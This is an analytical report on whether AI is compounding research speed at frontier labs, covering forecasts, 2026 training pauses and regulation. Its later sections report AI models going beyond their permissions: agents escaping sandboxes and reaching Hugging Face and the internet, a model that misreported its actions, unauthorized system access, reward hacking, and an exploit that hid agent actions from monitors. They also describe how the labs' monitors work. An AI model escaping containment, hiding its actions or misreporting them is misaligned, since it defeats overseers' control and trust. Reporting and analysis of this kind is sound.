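Cotra estimates that methods must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must become 4 to 9 times as productive to find better methods 2 to 3 times as fast with the same experimental compute.

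That would be enough to start the faster pace but not to sustain it, because researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that the uplift is now about tenfold, as if every researcher could do ten days of work in each calendar day. This is worth far more than hiring nine extra people per researcher.

Cotra's estimate is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. That figure seemed too high by Greenblatt's formula for a lab moving only twice as fast. Cotra's reasoning explains much of the gap, because growth in training compute dilutes the gain and ideas get harder to find. But the two figures' agreement is weak confirmation, since Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and the polls are weak evidence.

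A tenfold uplift would still not show that the loop is self-sustaining. If labor and experiments matter equally, that uplift multiplies research effort by about 3.2. Anthropic hasn't published how many ECI points its models gained over the year, but if they gained 20, effort rose by about 6% per point, well short of 15%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI, attributing less than half of it to AI once he accounts for growth in experimental compute. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of this compute to match. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute.

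The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because its researchers could now use them well, AI caused that purchase too. But acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues without extra chips from outside. So if Tadepalli is right, the loop inside the lab is weaker than METR's 80% figure suggests.

### Whether labor can replace compute

Suppose a lab's researchers become ten times as productive but its experimental compute stays the same. The benefit depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. If the two start out equally important, research effort rises as follows.

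| Elasticity of substitution | Labor rises 10-fold | Labor rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labor can't replace compute) | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

The difference between 0.5 and 1 is modest at first. But with a hundredfold gain in labor, the lab's effort stops at about twice its old level if the value is 0.5, and reaches ten times that level if it is 1. Early gains from AI are therefore poor evidence about what would happen after full automation.

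In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, tried to estimate σ. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind's covered the whole period. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, that would suggest compute can replace labor, whereas keeping the mix about the same would suggest the two are hard to exchange.

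Whitfill and Wu first measured compute as the total number of calculations and estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labor and compute replace each other easily. They then measured compute by how many experiments the size of a leading model a lab could afford. Models grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. With this second measure, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that labor can't replace compute at all.

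They preferred the second version but did not treat it as decisive. They had data on only four companies and had to guess many of the wages. They also inferred each lab's research compute from its training compute, using a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio differed between labs or changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

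Whether faster research feeds on itself depends on whether researchers need to test ideas on the largest models. If small experiments are good enough, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips. If every new generation of models needs larger experiments, that saving disappears.

### Limits beyond experiments

Better methods may also help only in larger final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements mainly benefited large models. In an extreme case, a lab with fixed training compute could keep discovering methods but get little benefit from them until it had more chips. But researchers may have found such methods because labs were scaling up and looking for methods that suited large models. A lab with fixed compute would have reason to look for methods that work well at smaller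 sizes.

AI agents may also run out of good ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and three others at METR tested agents on making the training code for NanoGPT, a small open language model, run faster. They estimated from interviews with people who had worked on the problem that each 1% increase in speed costs about $2,500 in human labor. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, when they seemed to have run out of easy improvements.

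The agents' curve comes from a single run on one problem, so better models or instructions might do more. But it casts doubt on another way the loop could speed up, in which labs reduce the compute needed to run trained models and so run more agents on the same chips. The extra agents help much less if they repeat searches that others have already finished.

In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's McCandlish similarly says METR's report concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If people still have to make those contributions, their time will limit research however many agents a lab runs.

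Data is another limit. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web text. A lab can remove bad text only once, so those gains don't repeat. New practice problems for reinforcement learning are more promising, because AI systems can help write them. Others argue that most past improvements have let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

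AI may also speed up only part of the work that goes into a model. If agents improve a process that makes up half the cost of training, efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this burst of progress a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the rest too. Some processes also have limited room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast.

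The acceleration could also be limited to tasks that are easy to check. Agents can test a faster training program in minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so it could speed up while broad capabilities lag.

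This separation might not last. An AI system that is good only at optimizing test scores might, for instance, discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with broad tasks too.

### The slower loop through revenue

So far, the model has treated chips as an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues also give a condition that includes the loop from revenue to more compute, and in it the terms add up:

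core loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1.

They haven't calibrated it, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The core loop contributes about 0.6. Suppose compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, and a lab's compute grows in proportion to its revenue. The total, excluding data, then passes 1 if each ECI point raises revenue by about 4%.

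Frontier labs appear to have exceeded that easily. Todd estimates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If models gained about 14 points that year, revenue rose by roughly 11% per point. But some of that growth came from customers finding uses for existing models, so better models alone had a smaller effect.

Revenue can also grow faster than the supply of chips. One lab can buy more chips without raising their price much, but all the labs together can't, and new data centers take years to build. No industry can keep growing several-fold a year indefinitely, because it would soon need more money than the economy produces.

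That could change if AI made the economy grow much faster, but there is little sign of this yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

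### Measurements that would narrow the range

Labs could replace many of these guesses with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how much of the models' improvement came from better methods. Like Chan and colleagues, they also ask for a breakdown of research spending. Measuring efficiency at several model sizes would show whether new methods work only on large models.

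The best way to measure whether labor can replace compute would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. That is expensive, so one proposal is to survey managers instead. A lab would ask them how much more progress a team would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

Suppose a manager answers 1.33 times, 1.33 times and 2 times. The first two answers multiply to 1.78, which is less than the third, so labor and compute contribute more together than separately. This matches the row for an elasticity of 0.5 in the earlier table. If the first two answers were both 1.41, they would multiply to 2, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1. Managers may guess badly, but approximate answers from several labs would still be useful because existing estimates of the elasticity range from about 0 to 2.58.

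The missing second term is harder to measure. A lab could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress on real research. Dividing the difference in progress by the gap in ECI points between the models would give a figure to compare with the 15% threshold. This test would also show whether the response is rising with each generation.

### From speed to dates

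Suppose a milestone, such as an AI system that can do all of a lab's research, is 24 months away at the old pace, and the work falls into four parts of six months each.

| Speed in each quarter of the work | Months for each quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 months |
| Twice the old pace throughout | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 months |
| 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the old pace | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 | 5.6 months |
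| 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1 times the old pace | 3, 4, 4.8, 6 | 17.8 months |

The last three cases are identical for the first three months. A month and a half later, the lab with compounding speed has finished half of the work, the one with constant speed about 38%, and the one with a fading boost about 34%. The compounding case is easy to recognize by then, but the other two are still too close to tell apart with a measurement like METR's.

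Steps that AI can't shorten limit how much compounding helps. If 6 of the 24 months consist of training runs and safety tests that take as long as before, the work takes 15 months instead of 12 with a constant doubling of speed, and 10.2 months instead of 5.6 with compounding. The compounding lab would then spend more than half its time on the fixed steps.

The starting distance to the milestone matters just as much. If it is 60 months away at the old pace, research at a constant double speed takes 30 months to reach it, and the compounding case takes about 14. Two forecasters can agree about the speed of research and still have timelines that differ by years because they disagree about how much work remains.

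### What the forecasts assume

Cotra's view is closest to the compounding case. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year of November 2026. By the calculations above, it is uncertain whether the acceleration will compound, which would require a gain close to or above 1, or one that rises quickly as models improve. Cotra does think it reasonable to expect researchers to speed up more and more as capabilities improve.

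Todd extrapolates a different trend, the rise in Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads. The index rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months to August 2026. At that rate, it would pass 50% around February 2027 and reach 93% by December. According to Mowshowitz, Todd expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But work that Claude leads under supervision isn't fully automated, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest.

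In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimate that METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 16 hours, which would have to double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, a working year for one person. At the estimated rate, models would be able to do half of such year-long tasks in the second half of 2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, that would happen in about the spring of 2030.

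That calculation assumes a steady rate, which METR's later findings suggest may be too slow for Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that the doubled pace is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Cotra also thinks this pace points to much shorter timelines than the AI 2027 team and most other outside researchers have projected.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. His forecast covers research ability, but not how quickly the successor would improve or whether it could do other kinds of work.

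A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

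| Forecast | Date made | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Todd | Autumn 2026 | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that can build its successor alone | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Calculated from the AI Futures Project's rate | April 2026 | Half of tasks that take a person a year | Second half of 2028 |
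| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. AI could automate a lab's research years before it outperforms the best lawyers, teachers and managers, especially if progress is fastest on tasks that are easy to check. Clark and the panel could therefore both be right. Cotra's conditional forecast is much harder to reconcile with the panel's, because superintelligence would presumably meet the panel's definition.

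The panel also answered before METR published its findings, and forecasters have tended to expect less acceleration than METR found. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. The surprise is a good reason to give earlier dates more weight, but it comes from a single company and doesn't show that the acceleration will compound.

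Cotra's extrapolation will be the first that outsiders can test. If the acceleration is compounding, Anthropic's models should be improving at well over twice the old pace by the spring of 2027. If the pace is still about double by then, that would fit a loop with a gain near 0.5, and superintelligence could arrive by November only if the remaining distance were much shorter than she has assumed.

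## What gives labs reasons to slow down

Labs sometimes slow down, although forecasts like these assume that they keep working as fast as they can. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for days or weeks, and OpenAI dropped a release it had planned for October. A lab that cares only about winning the race wouldn't do this unless going faster had started to have downsides too.

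### When a delay pays for itself

In the earlier example, finishing a model a month sooner was worth $600 million after serving costs, or about $20 million a day. A two-week delay therefore costs about $280 million. Suppose releasing the model on schedule risks an accident that would cost the lab $10 billion. The delay pays for itself if the extra safety work lowers the chance of the accident by at least 2.8 percentage points, for example from 5% to 2.2%.

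Suppose the same accident would also cost other people $90 billion. Counting everyone's losses, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of the accident by as little as 0.28 percentage points. If the delay would lower it by 1 point, a self-interested lab will release on schedule even though waiting would be better overall.

Liability law can close this gap by making the lab pay for the harm it does to others, but a company can't pay more than it has. Insurance may not cover the rest. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Liability therefore does the least to discourage the worst accidents.

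Smaller failures also cost money. Anthropic tells investors that it may have to withdraw or retrain a model after release "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Withdrawing a new model could cause a large loss, because models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

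Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* identifies the loss of business customers' trust as another risk. Anthropic has shown little sign of losing that trust so far. It disclosed in July that its models had broken into real computer systems, yet its annualized revenue still grew by about $10 billion in October. Customers might react differently to an accident that harmed them directly.

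Labs can also lose staff who think they are moving too fast. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. The State of AI reports that he had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety, and that he described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep advancing. One resignation has little effect on a company of 5,300 people, even if it is widely reported, but it would matter more if it made other researchers, who are scarce, reluctant to join.

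### The price of watching the models

Monitoring is the easiest of these costs to measure. Scripps News reports that Anthropic uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. If that share applied to the at least $5.93 billion Anthropic spent on compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2026, monitoring would have cost about $360 million to $710 million in those six months.

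*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's own monitoring system. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. If monitored inference took up half of a lab's compute, a 20% overhead would equal 10% of the total.

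Under Greenblatt's formula for a lab's pace, giving up 6–12% of research compute slows a lab by about 3–6%, which adds 5 to 11 days to a six-month project. Monitoring that used this much compute but prevented a single two-week halt during the project would save time overall, so even a lab that cared only about speed would have reason to do some monitoring.

Spending more on monitoring doesn't guarantee that it works. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't checked the fixes.

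### What the labs stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems.

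| Case | What stopped | What continued | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | To secure research systems, extend monitoring and gather evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Security tests using teams of agents | 11 days, until 1 October | An agent in training had reached the internet |
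| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | Work on the underlying model | No new date | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, and outside cybersecurity tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some environments | To add real-time monitoring and strengthen isolation |

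### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. On 7 August, OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its safety rules required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It began releasing Astra less than four weeks later, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

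Much of the August pause was in OpenAI's own interest, because agents that can break out of a test can also damage the lab's systems or expose it to claims from other companies. The delay to the largest run is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI held the run back partly to learn more about how its models behave, and outsiders wouldn't have known if it had gone ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run, for future versions of Astra, restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

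The September halt was shorter but broader. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline got around the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this alert was top-priority, the monitoring system worked much better than OpenAI's response, which came about two hours after that 30-minute limit.

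During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI found no easy way for the agents to do this without its monitors detecting them. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

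If the whole 11-day pause delayed the next release, it would cost $220 million at the example's rate of $20 million a day. OpenAI paused without any promise that its rivals would too, which the simplest race models don't predict. But the tests showed that the danger was real, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Another Hugging Face incident could have cost it more than the pause did. Restraint and self-interest both favored stopping, so it's unclear from this case what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

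### The model OpenAI didn't release

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits. In tests, it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying there is a trade-off for "anything regarding safety and alignment".

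In this case, OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to wait. A business can't safely give an agent access to its accounts or customer records if the agent exceeds its instructions and then hides that it did. OpenAI could also sell GPT-6 Astra while it waited, so it lost only the additional revenue from the newer model.

Shelving a release doesn't necessarily slow research. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6. Jain said the company has a particularly high bar for models it releases. A lab that sets a lower bar for internal use can withhold a model from customers while its researchers benefit from it.

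### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic announced its pause only on 31 August, after most of the training had resumed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company used the pause to build a detector for escape attempts. Some high-risk environments still needed human review or a better detector. Anthropic had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until the testers agreed to stricter rules.

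Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic says this effort began in early April, well before it knew about the break-ins. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

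Two earlier slowdowns show more clearly why a lab might stop to protect its own research. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to earn rewards without doing what its trainers wanted. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff had been creating environments faster than Anthropic's systems could check them. During the freeze, the company found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

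Anthropic later trained a model on 80 flawed environments to test their effects. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The company's released models didn't do this to the same degree. Because the training was deliberately bad, the experiment doesn't show that flawed environments caused the July break-ins, but it suggests that a month spent repairing such environments could make the next model better as well as safer.

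Even careful checks can miss a problem. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". If a lab can't detect a risk, it won't know that a delay would be worthwhile.

The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped, which reduced how far either company fell behind the other. There is no sign that they planned this. More likely, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems, and both found some to fix. Both pauses were shorter than the median frontrunner's seven-week lead, so they are weak evidence about whether a lab would give up a lead to slow down for longer.

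### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported that a rewrite in February 2026 removed this pledge, and that Anthropic would now commit to pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

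The new condition makes the promise much weaker. A lab level with its rivals would be free to continue even if its safeguards fell behind. Since the median lead lasts only seven weeks, Anthropic may rarely be far enough ahead for the promise to apply. The change makes commercial sense if a rival would otherwise take the lead and build an equally dangerous model. But every lab can reason this way, as in the earlier spending contest.

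Anthropic's public position has since moved towards collective action. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale on 1 June and three days later published an essay on the case for being able to pause AI. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, quotes the company as saying it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow" AI development. Supporting that option does not commit Anthropic to slowing down, and investors could still expect the company to keep going.

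By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed an open letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. On 12 September, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. Altman agreed with the call and pledged that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators.

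Embedded evaluators are easier to agree on than a slowdown because they take up little of a lab's time. They could also help with the later steps, since labs need some way to tell whether the others are keeping an agreement. But redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic would make this harder, because evaluators would need to be free to tell the other labs if one of them broke the agreement.

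The prospectus doesn't commit Anthropic to slow down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will go ahead with embedded evaluators, but any other slowing has to happen across the industry. Yeni Şafak quotes the prospectus's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthropic has said it would slow or temporarily pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same.

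Anthropic stopped some training on its own in August. This is consistent with its position because the company distinguishes pacing within a lab, where it puts safety ahead of speed in particular decisions, from pacing across the field. A short pause to repair training environments can be worth the lost time, but an open-ended slowdown gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so it is viable for a lab only if they slow down too.

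### Who supports a slowdown

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while US President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. However, supporting the idea is easy until a lab has to give something up. OpenAI is still working towards its automated researcher, and less than two months after Amodei's essay, METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled.

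OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to "safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement, and that safety may not keep up. But it also argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety. If that is right, slowing research toward one could delay some of the tools that would make it safer to continue.

A deal between competing labs to limit their research could break US antitrust law. Anthropic asks for a mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective", and making it lawful may require the government's help. But in late September, the Associated Press reported that Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI. Without government support, labs can still pause individually and share information about safety, but a binding agreement on pace would be legally risky.

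A long slowdown could reduce sales at Huang's company, which supplies many of the chips that labs use for training and research, but that doesn't make his objection wrong. If some capable developers didn't join a slowdown, they could take the lead, which is why Anthropic insists on being able to verify what its rivals do.

### Which rules reach research inside a lab

A rule can slow research by forbidding some of it, delaying the revenue from a new model, or making failures more expensive. A rule that only requires disclosure can also slow research if what the lab discloses alarms customers, investors or regulators, but the lab is still free to continue.

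California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to covering internal research. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Developers must also report serious safety incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who raise concerns. But each lab chooses most of what goes in its framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version with an explanation. The law mainly requires disclosure, though it also makes it harder for labs to ignore their published commitments.

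The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At the example's $20 million a day, that is worth about 72 minutes of lead time, so the fine alone wouldn't persuade a lab to give up even a day. A lab has more to lose if an investigation damages its reputation or if the law makes an employee confident enough to report a problem.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the California law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It too is mainly a disclosure law, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fast reporting could still affect research indirectly by giving other labs a chance to look for the same flaw in their own systems.

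Illinois requires audits, which make disclosures more reliable because someone other than the lab checks them. Audits can also cover internal research if the auditor examines how the lab uses its unreleased models. An audit doesn't by itself change what a lab earns from faster research, but a bad result would if it delayed a release, raised insurance costs or led customers to leave.

The EU AI Act has stronger penalties but leaves a large gap for internal work, because it exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Once a lab sells one of the most capable models in the EU, it must assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise from the model's development, and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, so the Act can affect how much a lab gains from faster research, as well as what it must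 disclose.

Fines under these rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million, which is what a week of lead time is worth in the example. Its 2026 revenue is likely to exceed $50 billion, which would raise the maximum in 2027 to at least $1.5 billion, or about two and a half months of lead time. But a lab that keeps a model for its own researchers avoids most of the risk of fines, which makes internal use more attractive compared with release.

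The White House accord has a wider reach on paper. Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which could all apply to unreleased models. But it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It doesn't directly change the return to faster research or create an enforceable duty to disclose. It also doesn't require a slowdown, so Nvidia could sign it even though Huang opposed one.

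A federal bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to Scripps News, it would ban artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who violate it. If the bill became law, some research would be worth less to a lab, even if it put the lab far ahead of its competitors. Congress would first have to define superintelligence precisely enough for labs to know which experiments to stop.
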